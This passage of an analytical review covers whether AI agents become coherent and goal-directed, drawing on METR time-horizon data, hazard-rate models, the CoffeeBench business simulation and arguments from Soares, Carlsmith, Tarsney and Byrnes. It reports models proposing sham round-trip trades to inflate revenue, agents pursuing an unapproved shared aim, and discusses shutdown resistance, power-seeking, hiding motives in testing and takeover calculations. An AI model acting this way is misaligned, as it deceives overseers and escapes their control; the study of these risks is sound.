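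*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, tries to reconcile the two sides partly by considering how much of an AI's learning people will supervise. Pope's examples involve close supervision, while Soares is thinking of a system that works things out for itself. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

### Warnings in advance

Soares expects few warnings. He predicts that models will keep improving on alignment tests before the turn, giving people a false sense of security. He says that most of the advance evidence he expects has already come in, and admits that this is an inconvenient feature of his view. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could models passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn. He doesn't specify the thresholds and expects only that he might recognize one when he saw it, so nobody can yet show that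 a model has passed one.

If coherence grows gradually, we should see intermediate stages. Some models would have partly merged values, and some would resist correction clumsily or only occasionally. Consistency would rise moderately from one generation to the next. The tests of language models' choices showed some trends of this kind, though not reliably. Even a steady trend would be compatible with Soares's view, because he expects the sudden change to come later.

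### When steady improvement looks sudden

Some apparent jumps come from the way people keep score. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the mistakes are independent. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, its chance of finishing is r¹⁰⁰:

| Chance of getting a step right | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Longest task with about a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
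| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

Between the first row and the last, the agent goes from almost never finishing to nearly always finishing, which someone who recorded only finished tasks would report as a sudden new ability. Yet the share of steps it gets right rises by less than 10 percentage points, and the length of task it can handle grows tenfold with each improvement.

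Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) made a similar point about language models. According to the reference page *Sharp Left Turn*, they argued that abilities that seem to emerge abruptly may be artifacts of measurement.

The same thing could happen with coherence. Suppose a researcher calls a model coherent if it shows no circular preferences across 100 sets of three options. The table's middle column gives the probability of passing for models whose preferences form a cycle in 10, 1 and 0.1 percent of sets. Journalists might report that coherence had suddenly arrived, although the rate of cycles had been falling steadily.

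But a jump of this kind can still have sudden consequences. If a harmful plan takes 100 steps, an agent in the first row is no threat and an agent in the third row probably succeeds. Anyone who had been counting mistakes per step could have foreseen the change.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measurements of how well AI agents do long tasks come from METR, a research organization. METR times people on a set of software and research tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success on a task from how long it takes people. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success.

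Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that this horizon had doubled about every 207 days. The 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter but had doubled about every 204 days. In transcripts of failed runs, they also found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, while an older one tended to repeat the action that had failed. Adapting to obstacles is part of being goal-directed, so this improvement is more direct evidence about the premise than the horizon is.

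METR (2026) describes an AI's horizon as the amount of human labor it can replace with a 50 percent success rate, and notes that the AI is usually much faster than a person. A five-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent works by itself for five hours. A model may finish a five-hour task quickly because it already knows a library that a person would have to learn. That knowledge would raise its horizon without making it any better at keeping to a purpose.

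The measurements are also least reliable for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the number that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. If a model succeeded at half of those 31 tasks, its success rate would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, even if the tasks were independent. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A sudden improvement beyond that length would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise.

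### A constant failure rate, tested on Claude Opus 4.5

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent is about equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need, however far it has come. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. If agents tended to lose their purpose as they worked, their failures should instead become more frequent later in a task.

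With a constant rate, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is therefore ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.322, times T₅₀. This fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly well. Its 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes, so the formula gives 19 minutes for the 80 percent horizon, and METR's figure was 15.

It does much worse on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken. METR estimated its 50 percent horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. The predicted 80 percent horizon is

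0.322 × 289 = 93 minutes,

but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figure from the same tests as only 27 minutes. Put the other way, a constant rate predicts 94 percent success on a 27-minute task, and the model managed about 80. The mismatch is large but not decisive. METR's range for the 50 percent horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and the lowest value would imply an 80 percent horizon of 35 minutes.

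Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^k).

Here λ sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k values around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, the predicted 80 percent horizon for Opus 4.5 is about 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too long. Matching 27 minutes would require a k of about 0.48. Ord had therefore expected the model to have a more human-like k, and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was close to those for other AI agents.

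A falling failure rate might mean that an agent settles into a long task and becomes less likely to go astray, which would be interesting evidence about coherence. The rate can also fall just because some tasks are riskier than others. If half of all tasks carry a 5 percent risk of failure per hour and the other half a 50 percent risk, 27.5 percent of attempts fail in the first hour. Most of the remaining attempts are at the safer tasks, so only about 20.5 percent of the remaining attempts fail in the second hour, even though the risk for each task stays the same.

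Ord noted in a 2025 footnote that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, could make it look as if failure rates fall within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this possibility is general enough to undermine the conclusion that they do fall. Such a mixture can produce curves of the kind METR fits whenever the 80 percent horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time) is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is about a tenth. The model's results therefore count against a single failure rate for all tasks, but each task could still have a constant rate.

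Zhao suggests using repeated attempts at the same task. If each task has a constant failure rate, a model should be as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as in one attempt at a two-hour task. In METR's older data, the five leading models succeeded in both one-hour attempts more often than in a single two-hour attempt, which suggests that failure rates rise during a task. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times, and it disappeared for the leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

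A rising rate might mean that an agent's mistakes pile up, or only that long tasks are harder for AI than the time humans take on them suggests. To tell these apart, researchers would need to run shorter and longer versions of the same task. Zhao's preprint has one author, who states that AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting. The proof that the curve alone can't settle the question rests on well-known mathematics and is more secure than the finding about leading models.

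### Ninety days in the coffee trade

Other tests have agents run a business. In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent operates a vending-machine business over a long simulated period, and a later version has several agents compete for the same customers. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supply chain with two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers. A separate agent runs each firm for 90 simulated days and takes hundreds or thousands of actions. The agents have to negotiate prices, roast beans before they go stale and avoid running out of cash.

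They put eight recent models in charge of one roaster, three times each, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. These are some of the average profits:

| Roaster run by | Net income over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 |
| A fixed set of pricing rules | $3,163 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 |
| A program that does nothing | −$2,806 |

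The best models can evidently pursue an assigned goal through a long series of decisions. The software around them helped by letting the agents keep notes and having each model summarize its history when it grew too long. Three of the eight models earned less than the pricing rules, which have no goals.

Sugiura and colleagues then gave both roasters a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices, so that both could record the sales as revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted. If the goal is profit, selling the same beans in a circle is as pointless as Mr. S. paying to get his first job back, but it does raise revenue. So one cannot call the trades incoherent without knowing what the agent was trying to achieve, and the researchers' revenue target determined much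 of that here.

### From one task to the next

Persistence within a task is weak evidence of goals that last beyond it. An agent may defend its coffee business for 90 days because its instructions say to maximize profit, then show no interest in coffee or money when the next user asks for a poem. But an unwanted aim that an agent forms during a task may last long enough to do damage, even if the agent drops it when the task ends. In July 2026, during an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents pursued a shared aim that nobody had approved.

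Some defenders of the premise argue that this distinction will matter less over time, because solving a new problem requires pursuing it through a long chain of smaller problems, and AI companies are deliberately training models to do that. Skeptics answer that people get better at many separate projects without having one project that all the others serve. The skeptics' description seems to fit the evidence from long tasks, in which each agent received its goal from outside.

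A direct test would give one model several unrelated long tasks, such as running a shop, debugging a program and planning a conference. Each task would let the model trade some success for something else, perhaps more computing power or a guarantee that it would not be replaced. If the model kept trading success for the same thing when the instructions gave it no reason to, that would be evidence of a goal it carries from task to task. If it traded for different things each time, or made no trades, its persistence probably came from the tasks.

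### What would favor either view

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* recently measured how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and the result looks surprising. The researchers had predicted from earlier models that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their estimate for Astra is in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, which used only mathematics. The horizon is continuous, so the jump can't be an artifact of a pass mark, though the researchers say they had too few long tasks. The jump is in capability, and nobody has shown that the model's preferences became more consistent at the same time.

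To look for a jump in coherence, researchers could test many saved versions of a model from one training run and record how often each version's choices conflict, rather than whether it passes a set threshold. A steady fall in conflicts would suggest gradual change, while a long flat stretch followed by a steep drop would suggest sudden change, especially if the drop appeared in kinds of choices that training had not covered.

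Researchers could let an agent study a record of its own inconsistent choices and write lasting instructions for its later runs. If its choices soon became consistent in areas the record didn't mention, that would support the idea that reflection removes inconsistencies quickly. If the agent corrected only the recorded cases, that would suggest reflection removes inconsistencies piecemeal, more as training does.

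Soares has said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, so testing his prediction about alignment requires a different experiment. Developers could train a model to accept shutdown, then make it much more capable through further training that never involves shutdown, and check whether it still accepts shutdown. Pope's view implies that it mostly would, while Soares's implies that it would stop accepting shutdown at some level of ability. Continued acceptance at moderate levels of ability would support Pope's view only up to those levels. It would be strong evidence for Soares's view if the model began to resist shutdown during the same stretch of training that made it far more capable.

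## Which difficulties reach systems that are only partly coherent

A network could push strongly toward an outcome even if its preferences contain cycles and gaps. Which of the idealized agent's problems it would share depends on how much coherence each one requires, and some require very little. Yudkowsky and Soares now defend a version of the premise that requires less coherence than the earlier one.

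### Wanting instead of maximizing

*Learning to Want*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to produce AIs that want things. "Want" here refers to goal-directedness. An AI wants something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it has human desires or feelings.

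| Step | The older argument | The 2025 argument |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Incoherent preferences lead to dominated strategies | Impressive results require getting past obstacles |
| Effect of development | Strong optimization removes visible waste | Training for difficult tasks produces systems that steer |
| Resulting AI | Looks like a maximizer of one utility function | Behaves as though it wants things |
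| What it aims at | Whatever its utility function ranks highest | Some outcome, not automatically the one its developers intended |

The new argument doesn't rely on the coherence axioms. A delivery robot with circular preferences about corridors still steers toward delivering its parcels, and Thornley's agent with preference gaps might also steer toward some outcome. Shah's twitching robot is no longer a counterexample, because it doesn't steer toward anything.

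But an AI that steers skillfully toward outcomes isn't necessarily dangerous. A taxi driver, for example, steers skillfully toward whatever address she is given. To be dangerous in the way Yudkowsky and Soares fear, an AI must either bring a goal of its own to its tasks or pursue an assigned goal by means that nobody wanted.

In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen gives an informal argument for the first step. He once believed that a little fine-tuning would leave a language model close to a harmless simulator. He explains that he had not limited his attention to models with useful superhuman capabilities. He argues that such a model must contain some account of why certain actions lead to certain future outcomes. This agrees with what Richens and colleagues proved about competent agents, but neither result establishes which outcomes such a model would choose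 to steer toward.

The utility theorem has a smaller role elsewhere in the supplement. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that anything pursuing some outcomes over others must either be inefficient or be well described by a set of beliefs and a utility function. They add that no finite mind is perfectly efficient, and conclude only that a mind doing a difficult task well must both predict and steer. Good predictors with the same information tend to agree because there is one world to predict, but minds equally good at steering can pursue different outcomes, as two skilled generals on opposite sides do. More computing power may therefore correct an AI's mistaken predictions without correcting its goals.

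Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate inefficiency with Aesop's fox, who leaps for some grapes, fails, and decides they were sour. If he later refuses to pay a rabbit a little to fetch them, he has either wasted his leap or missed out on cheap grapes. In a footnote, they specify that no "simple, time-independent" utility function fits his behavior. Those two adjectives are needed to answer Shah, but they are not in the theorem. Thornley would also object that an agent with preference gaps can be efficient without having a single utility function. Neither point much weakens the distinction between predicting and steering, which would hold even for a mind that steered toward different things on different days.

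### What each difficulty requires

The four relevant properties are steering within one task, a fixed ranking of outcomes across contexts, complete preferences, and reflection, which is the ability to examine and revise one's own values.

| Difficulty | What it requires | Would a partly coherent system show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | Steering within one task | Yes, if shutdown would prevent success and no other motive outweighs that |
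| Seeking resources and influence | Steering within one task; to accumulate without limit, a fixed ranking across contexts | Yes, for what the task needs; less predictably beyond that |
| Extreme pursuit of a slightly wrong goal | A fixed ranking across contexts, and preferences complete enough for one goal to outweigh everything else | Only if an open-ended goal dominates the rest |
| Keeping goals stable through self-change | Reflection, and a fixed ranking to preserve | Only in part, since its goals may drift |

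Resisting shutdown requires the least coherence. As the example from Soares and colleagues showed, even an agent with rough preferences may have enough to gain by disabling its shutdown button, and those preferences would not need to stay the same over time.

### When power is worth having

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out how far one can predict that an agent will seek power without knowing its goals. He assumes an expected-utility maximizer and draws its utility function at random, favoring no outcome over any other. He measures the agent's power by the range of lotteries it can choose from. If one option leaves open everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to take it. Staying alive and getting free information are usually options of this kind. Under more idealized assumptions, so is getting money or computing power.

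Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power can cover all of these choices and still predict what a random agent will do. His proof uses a case that is easy to follow with ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any single outcome to a probability of 25 percent, with the remaining nine at about 8.3 percent each. Two agents can disagree about which is better:

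| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 | **1.00** | 0.92 |
| Agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 | 0.11 | **0.25** |

Which option gives an agent more useful power depends on which outcomes would satisfy it. An agent satisfied by most outcomes wants to avoid the worst ones, while an agent satisfied only by the best outcomes wants a better chance of getting them.

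This difficulty mostly disappears when an agent can get near-absolute power, because it could then bring about almost any outcome and so do well by almost any utility function. Tarsney concludes that the prediction is strongest for AIs with a good chance of getting that much power. It is weak for AIs with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and may make an agent lose other things it values, as a person who seeks power can lose a quiet private life.

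Tarsney is skeptical that optimization will make AIs into expected-utility maximizers, though he assumes it for his proofs. This matters for partly coherent systems because he values an option as if the agent will keep maximizing the same utility function afterward. If a system's preferences will change with the next prompt, its later choices may not serve its present aims, so extra options are worth less to it. The assumption of a fixed utility function is more reasonable within one task. An agent running a coffee-roasting business has good reason to build up cash, whatever it would prefer in another conversation.

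### One open-ended wish among many

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge, untidy mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy. It will then always be able to do slightly better by using more matter and energy. If this is right, an AI's preferences can be open-ended as a whole even if they aren't well organized.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who criticized the book's argument shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, replies that an AI can have an ambitious motive without acting on it. Suppose an AI values following instructions at 90, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If success is certain, the AI attempts the takeover. If the chance of success is 80 percent, the attempt has an expected value of 80, so the AI keeps following instructions. Even if success were certain, an aversion to the necessary acts would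 stop the AI if it lowered the takeover's value by 15, to 85.

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that an AI would risk or give up almost nothing by taking over, so any benefit would be reason enough to do it. This may be true of a vastly superhuman system, but he is mainly concerned with AIs of intermediate ability, whose options developers can still restrict and whose labor might help make later systems safe.

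He accepts the old argument that a slightly wrong goal, pursued hard enough over the long term, would produce a world almost worthless to humans. But he objects that developers need an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to go rogue, which concerns how it chooses actions. They don't need one that they would trust to pursue any goal that hard over the long term.

### Tools, and assistants that choose their work

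*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the related argument that developers could aim for advanced AI that isn't globally coherent. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to maximize expected utility, partly for the reasons that Thornley and Petersen gave. They also argue that maximizing it is often impossible in practice. For some simple classes of utility function, an agent can work out choices that obey the axioms in a reasonable time. For a large class of others it cannot, so it must either settle for an approximation, or obey the axioms and give up on even approximately maximizing its original utility function.

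This is a good reason to expect very capable AIs to depart from the axioms, but it doesn't suggest that the departures will be harmless. A chess program, for example, can't search every continuation but still beats people.

A more hopeful observation is that many systems already work as tools. A route planner or a theorem prover stops when it finds an answer or runs out of time. It has no preference for continuing because it doesn't represent itself as something that could continue. If it has anything like a utility function, that function covers only the task and a limited time.

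General assistants are harder to keep local, since they move between tasks and know something about themselves and their users. A developer might give an assistant a separate reward for each context, written R(s, c) for state s and context c, and expect it to care only about the current job. But if the assistant adds up its rewards over time, its utility is

U = Σ R(sₜ, cₜ),

which is one global utility function. Suppose an hour of answering trivia questions is worth 9 to it and an hour of debugging is worth 4. It does its best at whichever job it has, but it gains 5 for every hour of debugging that it can talk the user out of. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this an incentive to manipulate contexts. Resisting shutdown is a special case, in which the new context never pays anything.

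An assistant of this kind would behave differently in different contexts, as language models do when they change personas. So the persona findings can't rule out that a model has a global goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a remedy that extends Thornley's. The assistant would have a complete ranking of the histories that share a schedule of contexts, but no preference between histories with different schedules. It could then work hard at debugging without favoring trivia. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build this into a system at scale. The safety comes from the lack of preferences between particular histories, and ordinary inconsistency would not reliably produce those gaps.

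### Preferences about actions

Carlsmith's alternative is to rely on motives that concern actions more than outcomes. Someone with a firm rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if she foresees that refusing will lead her to tell five lies later, because she isn't trying to minimize the number of lies, even her own. An AI could follow instructions in the same way. It would check whether an action obeys its current instructions, so it would accept shutdown if instructed to shut down, even though it could never obey an instruction again.

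One can describe such an agent as maximizing a utility function that changes from moment to moment, and Carlsmith points out that the theorems don't rule this out, since they don't refer to time. He grants that the agent's rules may put it at a disadvantage. But selection will remove them only if the disadvantage is large compared with the gains from other improvements. Similarly, a person who wants more success in life would usually do better to take a class in public speaking than to make herself immune to Dutch books.

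Carlsmith also thinks rules about actions tolerate errors better than long-term goals do. An image classifier can label most new photographs correctly even if it recognizes cats in a strange way and an attacker may be able to fool it with a picture that would fool no human. Flaws in its concept of a cat would matter much more if it were asked for the most catlike image possible. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI's behavior is safe if the two concepts agree closely enough on the dangerous choices it actually faces.

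Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith answers that developers could increase an AI's abilities only where it has no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. This plan is reasonable, but it requires developers to know what opportunities a more capable system would have to go rogue.

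Carlsmith lists several ways his own proposal could fail. An AI forbidden to lie could look for a way to take over without lying. If an AI gives a rule too little weight, it will break the rule for a large enough prize, and if it gives the rule too much, it may become too cautious to be useful. Unlike Barrington, he doubts that absolute prohibitions are the answer. An AI could also hide its real motives during testing. He calls it extremely dangerous to depend on strange, poorly understood motives to restrain systems smarter than people, and wants developers to end that dependence as quickly as possible.

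Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, expects AIs to have a mixture of two kinds of preference. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he calls a preference consequentialist if it depends on the state of the world after a course of action, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on what happens along the way. For example, an AI that wants its owner to be powerful eventually might lock him up, take control and hand it over later. That plan would violate a preference for him to remain in control throughout.

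Byrnes strongly expects superintelligent AI to have some consequentialist preferences, because wanting ambitious results is the best way to get them. He considers three arguments that it will have no others:

- Competition between AIs might eliminate every other kind of preference. Byrnes replies that the winner needs only enough consequentialism to stop rivals from appearing, and can keep its other preferences after that.
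- Reflection might lead an AI to discard preferences that get in the way of its long-term goals. He thinks this is probably wrong or overstated, though he is somewhat uncertain. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses her intelligence to be one and doesn't treat friendship as a rule to get around.
- Training might favor AIs that single-mindedly pursue reward. He takes this seriously for the usual kind of reinforcement learning, in which rewards depend only on outward behavior. He thinks human brains develop compassion by a different kind of reward, which AI researchers have barely explored.

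Byrnes originally attributed the expectation of pure consequentialism to Yudkowsky, but added a caveat after a commenter said this was a misreading.

A better version of the argument from reflection distinguishes wanting an outcome from objecting to doing something oneself. An AI that wants more people to be alive has a reason to build successors that want the same. An AI that only objects to committing murder itself has no comparable reason to pass on its objection, just as someone who hates touching insects may be happy for a friend to pick them up. People who value honesty and loyalty don't usually see these values as personal aversions of this kind, and would consider building a disloyal machine a betrayal. So whether an AI's rules survive when it modifies itself depends partly on whether they cover what it causes as well as what it does.

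### The human example

Humans are evidence that power doesn't require coherence. People make the inconsistent choices of the Allais paradox, abandon their resolutions and sit on boards where a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They have also dammed rivers, cleared forests and driven many species to extinction. Much of this damage was a side effect of farming, hunting and building by people who shared no overall plan. An AI, or a large number of AIs, could displace people without having one consistent aim if enough of their separate projects used up what people need.

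Byrnes gives the example of John von Neumann, who, like everyone, cared about more than distant outcomes. Byrnes is confident that an AI comparable to a million very fast, telepathic copies of von Neumann could still prevent any other AI from ever coming into existence. This weakens the claim that competition will keep pushing AIs toward full coherence, because such an AI could prevent that competition. The expectation that AIs will fall short of full coherence is also little reassurance, since an AI could be this powerful without it.

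The human example is encouraging in one respect, because it shows that capable minds can keep motives that restrain them. Many people won't lie or kill even when they would benefit, and some of them are very effective. It also isn't obvious that people who care only about wealth end up much richer than those who also want leisure time. However, hardly anyone has had a realistic chance of near-absolute power, which is when Tarsney expects the temptation to be strongest. People also restrain one another, and a much more capable AI might have no equals to restrain it.

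### Good values can drift too

An idealized agent with the wrong utility function is dangerous partly because it would protect that function from change. If its utility function were right, the same tendency would protect people. A system without stable values poses less of this danger, but it also gives people less of this protection.

Byrnes expects future AIs to keep learning as they work, by generating ideas, keeping the ones that hold up and building on them. Each new idea can give an AI options it had never considered and change how it understands its situation. Even if it has good intentions at one moment, he writes, "it becomes a different AGI as you run it". A trusted AI supervising it would have to learn the same ideas to follow what it was doing, and might change too. Byrnes doesn't think current models accumulate ideas this way to any significant degree, because what they learn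 outside training lasts only while it is in their context window.

Carlsmith gives an example of how a change in an AI's understanding could make a rule ineffective. The AI might have learned what lying is in terms like those of Newtonian mechanics. If it later came to think in terms more like those of quantum mechanics, its old concept of lying might no longer apply to anything it did, even though nobody had weakened its aversion to lying.

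Inconsistency between runs has a similar drawback. Suppose a model holds to any given value in 90 percent of runs, independently each time. A harmful scheme that requires cooperation across ten consecutive runs would succeed about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), but so would a safeguard that requires the model to refuse in all ten. Inconsistency therefore reduces risk if the harm requires long cooperation and other runs can repair a lapse, as Carlsmith hopes they could, but increases it if a single run can do something irreversible.

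Anyone who counts on a system's incoherence for safety therefore still needs its refusal to go rogue to survive new prompts, new ideas and further training. A system stable enough to keep that disposition might also keep others, including some that nobody meant to give it.
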